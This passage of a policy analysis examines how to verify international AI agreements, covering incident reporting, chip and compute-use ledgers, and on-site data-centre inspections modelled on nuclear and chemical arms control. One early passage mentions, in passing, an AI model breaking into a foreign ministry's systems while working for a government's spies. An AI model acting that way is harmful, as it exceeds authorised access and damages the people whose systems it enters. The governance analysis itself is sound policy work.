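The four-question test supports a network body for routine incident reports. Companies have a reason to hide failures, but their own regulators can require them to report and fine them if they don't. The regulators can then share reports through a common form and database, which costs less than each country building its own. None of this requires inspections in other countries. The national AI institutes in NAAIMES could help classify incidents, and computer emergency teams already know how to handle urgent technical warnings.

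Outside detection is limited because victims can complain only about what they notice, and in 2026 they mostly noticed nothing. The company's own staff are the people most likely to know about a hidden AI incident.

A home government may also know about an incident and not report it. It might want to protect its leading company before a big sale, or the model might have broken into a foreign ministry while working for the government's own spies. Other regulators in the network would then receive no report and have no right to ask for one.

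A small independent unit with powers like WHO's could fill this gap. It would accept reports from whistleblowers, victims and researchers, decide whether they were plausible, and privately ask the home government for an explanation within a few days. If the government refused to answer and the danger was serious, the unit could tell the other members. It would need a handful of analysts and a treaty or agreement that obliged governments to reply, but no inspectors.

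Member states would have to extend their laws to protect whistleblowers who report to the unit. California's law, for example, protects covered employees who go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not those who go to an international office. The unit would also attract malicious reports from angry ex-employees and rival governments, which is a good reason to question the home government privately before telling anyone else.

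The evidence for this unit comes from reactors, outbreaks and air crashes. In the 2026 AI cases with a public record, the US government quickly publicised what it learned, perhaps because its own agencies were among the victims. The unit would be a safeguard in case a government did not do so.

### Whether strict duties discourage reporting

A company can't report incidents it hasn't looked for. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts, published what it found, and drew public criticism from the White House and the Philadelphia police. A competitor might well conclude that not searching is safer. A law that punishes companies for every incident they report would also discourage them from searching.

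Aviation regulators have faced this problem for decades. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to send confidential reports of their mistakes to NASA, which does not regulate them. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration usually waives the penalty. This protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents.

AI regulators could do the same. Companies would have to report incidents that caused serious harm or gave a model unauthorised access to someone else's systems, and could report near misses in confidence. Regulators would fine companies for reporting late or concealing an incident, not for the incident itself, and victims could still sue. Companies would still have an incentive not to look for incidents, so the law should also require them to keep their test records and search them regularly. If California's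 15-day deadline ran from the date by which a company should have searched, Anthropic would have had a much stronger reason to find the false tip in August.

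## Accounting for computing power

Compute accounting is meant to reveal large AI projects that nobody has declared, whereas incident reports concern models that somebody already knows about. The method comes from nuclear inspectors, who use it to check whether uranium or plutonium has gone missing.

### How nuclear material accounting works

The operator of a nuclear plant divides it into areas and keeps a running record of the material in each. At intervals it also counts and weighs what is there. The gap between the record and the count is called material unaccounted for, and the US Department of Energy gives a formula for it that amounts to this:

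*Material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock*

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg, ships 190 kg, and finds 507 kg at the closing count. According to its records, it should have 510 kg, so 3 kg is unaccounted for.

Whether a 3 kg gap is alarming depends on the material. Sealed fuel assemblies can be counted, so the gap should be zero, and anything else points to a mistake or a theft. Powders, liquids and gases have to be measured, which always involves some error, and a little material stays behind in pipes and filters. The operator therefore estimates the measurement error and compares the gap with it. A 3 kg gap is unremarkable if the typical error is 2 kg, but needs an explanation if the typical error is half a kilogram.

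The IAEA, the best-known international inspectorate, leaves most of the bookkeeping for nuclear material to operators and national authorities. Operators measure the material and keep the records. A national authority checks the operators, sends reports to the IAEA and arranges access for its inspectors. The IAEA then verifies the records independently. Under the standard agreement, each state must maintain its own accounting system. The committee that designed these agreements in 1970 wanted national organisations to lay as much of the foundation for international checks as possible.

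### Two ledgers for AI

Accounting for compute would take two ledgers, one for the chips and one for what they do.

| | Chip ledger | Use ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One AI chip | One chip-hour |
| What goes in | Chips made or received | Chips in service, multiplied by the hours in the period |
| What comes out | Chips sold, moved or scrapped | Declared workloads, idle time and repairs |
| Expected gap | Zero, because chips can be counted | Above zero, because use has to be estimated |
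| What a larger gap may mean | Lost, smuggled or hidden chips | A poor estimate or an undeclared training run |

Chips resemble nuclear fuel assemblies and chip-hours resemble powder, except that chip-hours cannot be stored. Unused chip-hours are lost, so the use ledger has no opening stock and each period has to balance by itself.

Governments would need both ledgers, because knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal what it is computing. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that inspectors in a data centre would find no physical trace that distinguishes permitted from prohibited computation, so evidence for the use ledger has to be collected while the chips are running.

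### Keeping track of the chips

Chips are easiest to register when they are new. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and that only three firms make the special memory that AI chips need. Officials could record each chip at a handful of factories and follow it to the data centre that installs it. Every later sale would appear in the seller's books as a shipment and in the buyer's as a receipt.

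Existing chips are harder to trace. The research group Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Epoch AI has matched only 15% of the chips to specific data centres, although it looked only for large data centres.

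These gaps matter because small sites can be hidden. Analysts usually measure chip stocks in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably find an undisguised data centre of about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site with 1,000 may have the same cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket. Governments are more likely to catch such a site by noticing that its chips never reached their intended destination.

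Smuggling is the obvious way for chips to go unaccounted for. Smugglers use grey markets and front companies, and customs officers have no simple way to detect chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) contrasts chips with nuclear material, which can be detected at a border because it is radioactive. Comparing the seller's and buyer's records of each sale would at least show which shipments had disappeared. This would work poorly if the importing government wanted the chips and left them out of its own records.

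Location checks could help account for chips. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within five milliseconds of the server sending its message, the chip is no more than 500 km away, provided nobody has stolen its signing key. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have demonstrated such checks on Nvidia H100s.

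In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) study methods that governments could introduce in about a year. They group the methods by whether they verify where a chip is, who is using it, or whether the use is allowed. They expect that the same methods could help monitor a future international agreement.

The US Congress has been working on the first of these. The Chip Security Act would require location verification for advanced AI chips and make chipmakers report possible diversion, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes periodic check-ins with a server as one way to comply. In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, a news item on Senator Banks's website, reported that the bill was expected to become part of the Senate's annual defence bill. The Senate has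 passed a separate bill to reward people who report chip smuggling, according to Rocco's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Stop Stealing our Chips Act*.

Trade associations want proof that location checks on chips work at global scale before the checks become compulsory. The CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group, replies that the chips already send data on their temperature and power use, and that nobody can prove that a system works at global scale without deploying it. Starting with new chips and a few large customers would address much of the industry's concern.

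These bills serve American export controls, so they cover chips that leave the United States and give the results to Americans. The results could be good evidence for an international chip ledger, but other governments would have to trust Washington's account of them, and they would not include chips that stayed in the United States.

### Checking what the chips do

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed plan for a use ledger in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They ask how a government or company could prove to a suspicious outsider that it was obeying a rule about AI. They consider only projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. They count compute rather than electricity because AI chips have few other uses.

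Baker and colleagues separate declared uses of compute from undeclared ones, and divide each into two subgoals.

| Subgoal | What it should catch | One way to check |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A: Declared uses happened as described | A company declares one job and runs another | Rerun random parts of the job and compare the results |
| 1.B: Declared uses follow the rules | A company openly declares a model that breaks the rules | Test the declared model, data and code |
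| 2.A: Known data centres have no large undeclared uses | A company fits an extra training run between declared jobs | Compare total chip use with the declared jobs |
| 2.B: There are no large hidden clusters | A company keeps chips in a building it never declared | Follow chips from the factory to the scrapyard |

Subgoal 2.B relies mainly on the chip ledger, and subgoal 2.A relies mainly on the use ledger. The use ledger also depends on subgoal 1.A, since a company could otherwise invent a harmless job to account for missing hours. Evaluators are responsible for subgoal 1.B.

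A cheat will choose whichever subgoal is easiest to get around, so even excellent meters in declared data centres are of little use if nobody looks for undeclared ones. Some rules need less checking. A cap on how much computing power each country may own requires only subgoal 2.B, because the cap applies whatever the chips are doing.

Baker and colleagues describe three kinds of technology that could do the checking.

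**Features inside a chip** could keep a signed record of the programs it ran. This would give the clearest view, and some of the necessary parts exist. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions of *confidential computing*, which lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without showing each other the data. The UK AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot evaluation with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. But these features have a mixed security record, and a government determined to cheat would have physical possession of the chips. Hardware flaws usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

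**Network taps** copy a sample of the data passing between servers, and analysts check whether it fits the declared job. Engineers could add taps to existing data centres, but taps between individual chips would require a redesign of proprietary hardware. At least a terabyte of data would also pass through each tap every ten seconds, so the tap could keep only a small sample or would have to analyse the data as it passed. In 2025 nobody knew how to show from such data that a cluster had run only the declared program. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) builds on this approach by proposing a way to record everything that enters and leaves a cluster, even if neither side trusts the other's processors. It does not address whether the declared jobs are allowed or whether there are other clusters.

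Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as electricity use and temperature. They are the closest equivalent to the scales in a nuclear plant, and operators could fit them to existing equipment. Putting one on every chip would require making millions of sensors, so one per server rack would be cheaper, though less precise.

Sensor readings are hard to interpret because a busy chip may be doing little useful arithmetic. Its utilisation, the share of its theoretical maximum speed that it achieves, ranges from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the job and the skill of the programmers. Baker and colleagues suggest three ways to deal with this. The verifier can assume that every declared job ran efficiently and accept only the chip-hours that an efficient operator would have needed. It can estimate the number of operations from electricity use and limit how many of them may be repeats,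 since training software often recalculates results to save memory. Or it can check whether the pattern of power use over time matches the declared job.

A wrong assumption about utilisation could lead the verifier to accuse an honest company or miss a dishonest one. If the verifier assumes 50% utilisation but an honest company manages only 40%, the verifier will accept four-fifths of the company's chip-hours and question the rest. If the verifier lowers its assumption to 40% to be fair, a more efficient company that reaches 50% can hide a fifth of its hours. Baker and colleagues propose helping less efficient companies to improve, which would allow a stricter assumption for everyone.

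Their other three methods rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Governments could use these soonest because none of them needs new technology. Google's paper on its Gemini models listed 1,254 contributors, and it would be hard to keep that many people quiet. But a secret project would involve fewer people, and the number would fall further as AI takes over more of the work.

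Baker and colleagues conclude that all six methods could eventually provide largely separate checks, but that the technical ones will probably be possible to evade until much more research is done. Funding has been small. They found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of devices, and announcements in 2025 of a further $2–10 million for hardware controls more generally.

### What a five per cent gap can hide

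A large data centre shows how precise the use ledger must be. Suppose a company runs 100,000 H100-equivalents, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, for 90 days at 40% utilisation. Over those 7,776,000 seconds, they would perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations.

*100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7,776,000 × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations*

The company declares its jobs honestly, and the verifier can account for 95% of the total. The remaining 5% is about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. The unexplained remainder is about 16 times that limit.

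Nobody has cheated in this example, and a 5% gap would be a good result given how uncertain the utilisation estimates are. But a company that had secretly trained a prohibited model could show the same gap, and the verifier could not distinguish the two cases using only the totals. To rule out a prohibited run, the verifier would have to account for all but about 0.3% of the operations.

Closing the books more often helps only a little. Suppose the verifier makes a 5% error each day, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Over 90 days these errors partly cancel, and the typical error in the total falls to about 0.5%, which is still 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations and above the limit. If the verifier also misjudges how efficient the company is, that error will be in the same direction every day and won't cancel.

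A better justification for frequent accounts is that they can reveal a run sooner. Five per cent of the cluster, or 5,000 chips, could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about six days. A verifier that closed its accounts every quarter might discover the run months after the company had finished the model. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that detecting a run after the model is trained and copied provides information but not a warning.

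The size of the limit matters as much as the accuracy of the meters. Koopmanschap and Barten compared the limits in several proposals and found strict ones ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. At 10²⁵, the 5% gap would still be larger than the limit. At 10²⁷, the whole data centre could not break the rule in 90 days, even if the company declared nothing. Simple accounting is therefore good enough for a high limit but far too imprecise for a very low one. Unfortunately, a limit meant to hold back dangerous models has to fall as algorithms improve. Recent models also gain ability by using more compute when they answer a question, which a limit on training does not cover.

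Governments have to decide how much doubt they can accept, and experts can't settle that for them. Daley's example is the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests. Scientists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States and the Soviet Union discussed inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States asked for seven. They never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

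When there is a gap in the accounts of a company's computing power, Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier first ask for an explanation, then look more closely at the data centre or jobs concerned. If doubts remained, it could ask for more intrusive checks and, in an extreme case, demand that the company switch off the chips during the investigation. A company that had kept detailed records could usually clear itself early on.

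### Rented chips and trade secrets

Many developers rent their chips. Suppose a company in one country rents from a cloud provider in another, which keeps its machines in a third. The developer's government receives the declaration, the provider's government can demand the billing records, and the third government has the chips on its register, so no single regulator can check all three records against each other.

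A developer could also divide a training run among several providers, so that each sees only an ordinary customer. Daley treats this as a problem of accounting and attribution, distinct from finding a hidden cluster. Regulators could deal with much of the problem by giving every large project a reference number, which each provider would report with the chip-hours it sold. They would also need to know who controlled each customer, because a company could otherwise rent under several names.

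If a rented cluster breaks the rules, it may be unclear whether the customer, the provider or the government is responsible. Baker and colleagues suggest using whether the provider met its duty to report as evidence. A provider that promptly reports a suspicious customer is probably innocent, but one that should have noticed the problem and didn't report it may not be.

Commercial and military secrecy is a harder problem. Daley points out that even a series of plain totals might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable a country's computers are and how quickly it could mobilise them. Better AI could extract more from the same records years later. A state that fears this will disclose less, which makes other states more doubtful and leads them to demand more access. Daley therefore thinks better monitoring technology could make an agreement harder to reach.

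Baker and colleagues offer a partial solution, a small cluster of computers that both sides guard. It would process one side's confidential records and release only a short answer, such as whether the books balanced. This would protect secrets well if they did, but if they didn't, somebody would need to see more to find out why. That could happen often for a use ledger with ordinary errors. Governments would do better to agree beforehand on what a verifier may see at each stage of an inquiry.

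### Who should keep the books

The two ledgers give similar answers to the four-question test, but the use ledger is harder to check from outside.

| Question | Chip ledger | Use ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from a false report? | Large: unlisted chips can train an undeclared model | Large: a company can pass off a secret run as idle time |
| Detectable from outside? | Partly: foreign factories and sellers have their own records | Rarely: electricity use shows that chips are busy, not why |
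| Entry needed? | Seldom, apart from occasional counts | Yes, to fit and check the meters |
| Better done once? | Yes: most sales cross a border | Yes: one meter design and one way to estimate use |
| Body | National registers, matched by a neutral unit between rivals | National declarations, tested by a neutral unit between rivals |

National agencies can register chips and collect declarations because they have legal power over the data centres and cloud providers in their countries. Those companies already record their purchases and bill customers by the hour. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) proposes a confidential "Hardware Inventory Report" modelled on the lists that nuclear plants send to the IAEA. Krawec rates its feasibility as low because it would need a central body with the power to demand it. But a national regulator could demand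 the same report under its own law, and an international body could be added later. Krawec considers voluntary disclosure by companies more feasible in the short term, and it could begin before any law is passed.

Allied countries could match their registers through a shared database and a small office. If a Japanese register showed fewer chips arriving from the United States than the American one showed leaving, the two regulators could probably resolve the discrepancy by phone.

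Rival states need a neutral body to compare their records of computing power. The United States and China are unlikely to give each other full lists of their data centres, but each might give one to a unit that worked for both and published only the discrepancies. Baker and colleagues note that governments may find it easier to trust a third party not to steal their secrets. They also warn that a third party would take longer to set up and would lack the great powers' intelligence. The unit should therefore be able to receive tips from governments.

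The unit would also have independent records of many of the chips, because the factories that make them are mostly in neither country. Getting TSMC's records would take some diplomatic care, since Taiwan is not a member of the UN. Chips that China makes for itself would be harder to check, because only Chinese records would show how many there were.

It is even more important to have a neutral unit handle the meters than the lists, because neither side would trust a meter the other had built. Baker and colleagues recommend one simple, published design, with each side free to take apart a random sample. The unit could buy, calibrate and seal the meters, and choose which ones to examine. It should also set the assumed level of utilisation, because that figure determines how much computing a company could hide. Its staff could do most of this work from an office, visiting sites only to fit meters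 or resolve discrepancies.

Governments could test how well such a unit would work without a treaty. Daley describes how an international group of scientists spent two decades testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the nuclear test ban. AI is moving too fast for that, but a trial could take a few months. A company could let outsiders meter one of its clusters while its engineers ran a set of declared jobs and, on some days, a secret extra one. If the outsiders could not tell which days included the secret job, governments would know not to sign an agreement that relied on detecting such jobs.

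## On-site verification

Only people inside a data centre can check whether its racks hold the declared chips, whether anyone has tampered with the meters, and whether the computers ran the listed jobs.

### A visit to a data centre

No international body has yet inspected an AI data centre, so the steps below draw on proposals for AI and on how nuclear and chemical inspectors work. Suppose a company has declared 50,000 chips at one site.

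1. Notice. The inspectorate tells the government which site it will visit and when. Both sides have already approved a list of inspectors, so they don't argue about names. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests that inspectors should be able to reach every site within 12 hours from an international airport.
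2. Entry. The host's guards check the team's instruments. The team watches the exits so that nobody can take chips out.
3. Counting chips. The inspectors pick serial numbers at random from the declared list and find those chips. They also pick racks at random and check that every chip in them is on the list, because the first check would not reveal extra chips.
4. Seals and sensors. The inspectors look for broken seals on the racks and test the cameras and meters. The IAEA relies heavily on such equipment, with more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras at nuclear sites.
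5. Interviews. The inspectors ask technicians and engineers what they have been working on. The draft treaty would let the home government sit in to prevent misconduct, but a nervous employee may then say very little, so staff also need a confidential way to reach the inspectorate.
6. Sampling workloads. The inspectors choose a few declared jobs at random and have parts of them rerun on computers that both sides trust.
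7. Report. The team states whether its findings match the declaration, and the host can comment. The report leaves out anything that has no bearing on the agreement.

The count needs only a small sample. If 500 of the 50,000 chips are missing, a random sample of 300 serial numbers has about a 95% chance of including at least one, because the chance of including none is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At 40% utilisation, 500 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in about two months. If only 50 chips are missing, the same sample has about a 26% chance of including at least one, but 50 chips would take about 19 months to complete that run.

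### Routine, short-notice and challenge inspections

A *routine inspection* follows an agreed schedule and covers sites that the state has declared. It is good for confirming ordinary records, but a company that knows the date can hide problems beforehand. A *short-notice inspection* covers the same sites with only hours of warning. A *challenge inspection* can cover any site, declared or not, when another state suspects a breach.

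Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have the best-known right to request challenge inspections, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out. The OPCW can begin an inspection within 12 hours of notifying the state, according to *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024). The draft AI treaty would allow 24 hours.

If a company had 24 hours before a challenge inspection, it could stop a prohibited training run and erase the files within minutes, but moving thousands of chips would take much longer. Challenge inspections are therefore better at finding hidden chips than at proving what the chips were used for. Under the draft treaty, officials from another party could watch the site while they waited and search anyone who left.

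*Managed access* is a set of rules that lets inspectors answer their question while the host hides everything else. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host can cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to a few rooms they choose at random.

An instrument that reveals only the agreed fact is even better. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives an example from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the similar-looking SS-25. Inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads and caused little disruption. No equivalent detector can show whether an AI model is dangerous. A limit on compute is easier to check because inspectors only have to establish how much computing took place.

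### Inspectors in place of unfinished technology

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready. For example, if governments wanted to know where all the AI chips were, inspectors could have started counting chips and installing cameras at once, while chips that securely report their own location were then at least two years away.

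Scher and Thiergart's most promising example concerns the cables between chips. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while running a finished text model requires them to exchange much less. Inspectors could have a data centre divided into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The company could still serve its customers but could not easily combine the groups for a large training run. Cameras and occasional visits would show whether anyone had changed the cables, without inspectors seeing any code. However, slow connections could rule out image and video services, and new training methods might need less communication.

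Inspectors could also use one intrusive visit to make later ones less intrusive. They would read the code for a permitted job, record the chips' power use as the job ran, and leave a meter behind. If the power use later differed from the recorded pattern, they would ask why.

Physical access helps less when inspectors need to know exactly what a computer did. To rerun a job, they need the company's code and sometimes its model, which Scher and Thiergart think a government might guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons.

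Verification technology is still unevenly developed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as usable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. It also cites a four-level scale for AI audits whose top level, which combines short-notice visits with destructive tests of sample chips, is not yet feasible. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by Chinese and Western researchers, describes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches. Site visits presumably belong mainly to the first. Shih and colleagues say that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing with governments and companies.

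### A draft treaty with inspectors always present

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would stop the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. It has the most detailed plan for on-site verification.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a model with up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Advance report, then approval by American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
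| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited, apart from approved exceptions |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Prohibited, apart from approved exceptions |
| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together | Allowed only at declared, monitored sites |

The last rule makes the others enforceable. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own that many. The chips would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴, so an unmonitored group this small could not easily complete a prohibited run.

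This reasoning depends on training methods staying the same. The draft cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, about five chips could do the work of 16 after one year, and fewer than two after two years. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on better training methods, and check compliance partly by interviewing researchers and placing auditors in some organisations. Few governments would accept these measures.

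Each party would have 120 days to move its larger groups of chips to declared sites. Inspectors, cameras and sensors would then monitor chip use continuously. If this monitoring didn't provide enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

Scher and colleagues point out that American nuclear power stations each have two resident government inspectors, and that meat companies can't slaughter animals unless federal inspectors are present. These examples show that businesses can work under constant inspection, but the inspectors are American officials, and putting foreign inspectors in a commercial data centre would be a much bigger step.

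The United States and China would each verify compliance independently. A shared technical body would coordinate their work and be required to give both governments everything it learned, unfiltered. This makes sense for two powers that trust only their own analysts, but the other parties would rely largely on American and Chinese judgement.

Military and intelligence sites could have more automated monitoring and fewer visits from foreigners. The draft acknowledges that different rules for different sites might seem unfair. A more serious problem is that a government planning to cheat would probably do so at a military site.

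Scher and colleagues accept that governments lack the political will for the full agreement and propose reaching it in stages. Based on nuclear history, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) similarly recommends starting with an incomplete system that already has the legal authority to expand, so that governments can close its gaps quickly if they become more worried.

### Who should inspect

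Rival countries can inspect each other directly. Under the INF Treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. They could weigh vehicles and sometimes X-ray them, but could not go inside the factory. Each government could rely on inspectors it trusted, without creating a new organisation. At an AI data centre, inspectors at the gate could see chips arriving and leaving, but not what the chips inside were computing.

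A treaty body could carry out the inspections, as the IAEA and the OPCW do. Both employ people from many countries and report to all their members. Such a body can even work with governments that cannot join the treaty. Taiwan, for example, admits IAEA inspectors to its nuclear sites under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. It could accept inspectors at its chip factories in a similar way.

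Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty under which a network of national AI institutes would jointly set a compute threshold and repeatedly test models above it during development, with access to the models' inner workings. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the government responsible would have to pause the project. Accredited private firms could audit companies' security and management. However, Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international institution might be better for visiting data centres because it would reduce suspicion between states.

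China would also need an institute with enough authority to join the network. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists eight interested Chinese ministries, agencies and other bodies, as well as new technical networks, but no clearly empowered evaluator of frontier AI risks.

Inspectors from countries without leading AI companies would have less reason to favour or spy on anyone. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* proposes Australia as a contributor for this reason, but accepts that Beijing would not see it as neutral because of its alliance with the United States. A mixed team might therefore include Australian, Brazilian and Swiss inspectors, with American and Chinese specialists helping to design the meters and analyse the results from outside the building. Both powers would then have a say without sending their engineers into each other's data centres.

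Past treaties offer some evidence on which arrangement governments choose. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, analysed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015, using a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. Institutional inspectors, who work for an international organisation, appeared in 47.4% of the multilateral mechanisms and 4.9% of the bilateral ones. If each mechanism belongs to exactly one of these groups, that is 18 of 38 and 3 of 61.

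This supports the idea that two rivals can inspect each other but a large group needs a common body. It is weaker evidence that a common body works better, because the data cover what governments agreed to, not how many cheats they caught. More than half of the multilateral mechanisms had no institutional inspectors. One treaty can contain several mechanisms, so the 99 are not independent cases.

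Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by the parties. This makes sense because a permanent organisation can maintain cameras and sensors for decades and use them on behalf of all its members. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore recommend a new AI inspectorate that would rely mainly on continuous monitoring and send people when something looked wrong. They warn that AI is harder to inspect than chemical weapons because the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, and because inspection methods would need constant revision.

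### Intelligence and open sources

Inspectors also need to know which sites to visit. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* distinguishes methods that need the suspected state's permission, such as visits, from national technical means, such as satellite images, which need little or none. Governments would probably find a hidden data centre through spies or satellites before inspectors found it.

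Intelligence has prompted inspections before. In the early 1990s the IAEA demanded a special inspection in North Korea after member states supplied intelligence about undeclared plutonium. Wasil credits whistleblowers with exposing Iran's secret nuclear work, which IAEA inspectors then investigated.

Arms treaties sometimes protect this kind of spying. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten clauses against interfering with other parties' national technical means and seven against hiding things from those means, all in bilateral treaties. Some multilateral treaties have such rules too, and the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe contains both. The draft AI treaty would apply both rules to every party and would also oblige governments to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum.

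Intelligence gathering becomes less useful as sites get smaller, and Scher and colleagues expect those with fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to follow chips from the factory rather than search for buildings. An inspectorate should treat tips from governments with caution, since a government could use a false one to get inspectors into a rival's laboratory.

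Some of the IAEA's methods would carry over to AI. Krawec compared 24 of them with possible AI equivalents. Many rely on measuring nuclear material, but others only require collecting and comparing information. Krawec rates an open-source database as one of the easiest to copy. The IAEA's version gathers news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day, and analysts spend five minutes to an hour a day checking them. Researchers could build one for AI without permission from any government or company.

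Krawec also recommends copying how the IAEA compares states' reports with inspectors' findings and other sources. A company can falsify its own report, but it is much harder to make the report agree with shipping records and job advertisements it doesn't control.

### The case for an inspectorate

For an agreement between rivals, the four-question test points to an inspectorate. A cheat could gain a great deal, outsiders would rarely notice, the checkers need to get in, and one team can serve every party. But an inspectorate is worth having only if five further claims hold:

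- Some breaches are visible only from inside a site.
- Governments would believe international inspectors more readily than the host or a rival.
- Inspectors can do their work without taking secrets away.
- Somebody will send them where they are needed.
- A state that refuses them entry will suffer for it.

Satellites and electricity bills can show that chips are running, but not what they are computing. The EU, the United States and China all have rules requiring companies to report on their own models. However, the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the Secretary-General's scientific advisers, concludes that these reports don't replace outside verification. An agreement with a very high compute limit might need few on-site inspections, because only enormous data centres could exceed the limit.

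The claim about credibility is also reasonable, because a neutral inspector has less to gain from a false finding than the host or its rival does. But a great power may distrust any international body. Washington has already objected to the UN's scientific panel on AI, even though the panel has no power to inspect. The draft treaty's provision for separate American and Chinese verification would help address this distrust.

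### Theft of secrets

An inspector who counts chips learns little beyond the size of a data centre, while one who reads code can learn how a company trains its models. The draft treaty cites an estimate that one idea, the transformer design behind most modern language models, cut the computing needed for a given result about sevenfold. An inspector who saw an unpublished idea of that value could remember it without copying a file.

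International inspectors may still spy or leak secrets. In the 1990s, American intelligence agencies used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Penalties help, and IAEA staff can face criminal charges for leaks, but a government can protect a spy who returns home. Inspectors could also leave for well-paid jobs at a competitor of the company they inspected.

Governments could reduce the risk by excluding code from the ordinary right of entry. Inspectors could still count chips, examine seals and check cables. A guarded cluster that both sides trusted would rerun the jobs and report only whether they matched. The draft treaty goes further and gives inspectors supervised access to training code and data for every run above 10²² operations, though they could not take any of it away. This access may be necessary for the treaty's ban on new training methods, but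 it would make the treaty much harder for companies and their governments to accept.

So the claim holds for most physical checks but is doubtful for code. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes the general problem as a trade-off between transparency and security. Better instruments could ease that trade-off, so governments that want inspections in five years should fund research on them now.

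### Challenge inspections that nobody requests

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have been able to request challenge inspections since 1997, but none has done so. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states don't use such rights when a great power backs the suspect. Wasil notes that the OPCW opened no official investigation after the United States determined in 2024 that Russia, itself a great power, had used chemical weapons in Ukraine.

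A government has reason to hesitate before demanding an inspection, because an accusation damages relations and may reveal a spy. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish, and the accused may demand an inspection in return. The right to demand inspections could still deter cheating without anyone using it, but there is no good way to tell whether it does.

The draft AI treaty would make the problem worse, because its governing council would initially have two members, the United States and China, and both would have to agree to any challenge inspection. Either could block an inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's executive council votes against it. An AI treaty should have a similar rule, and neither the accuser nor the accused should vote.

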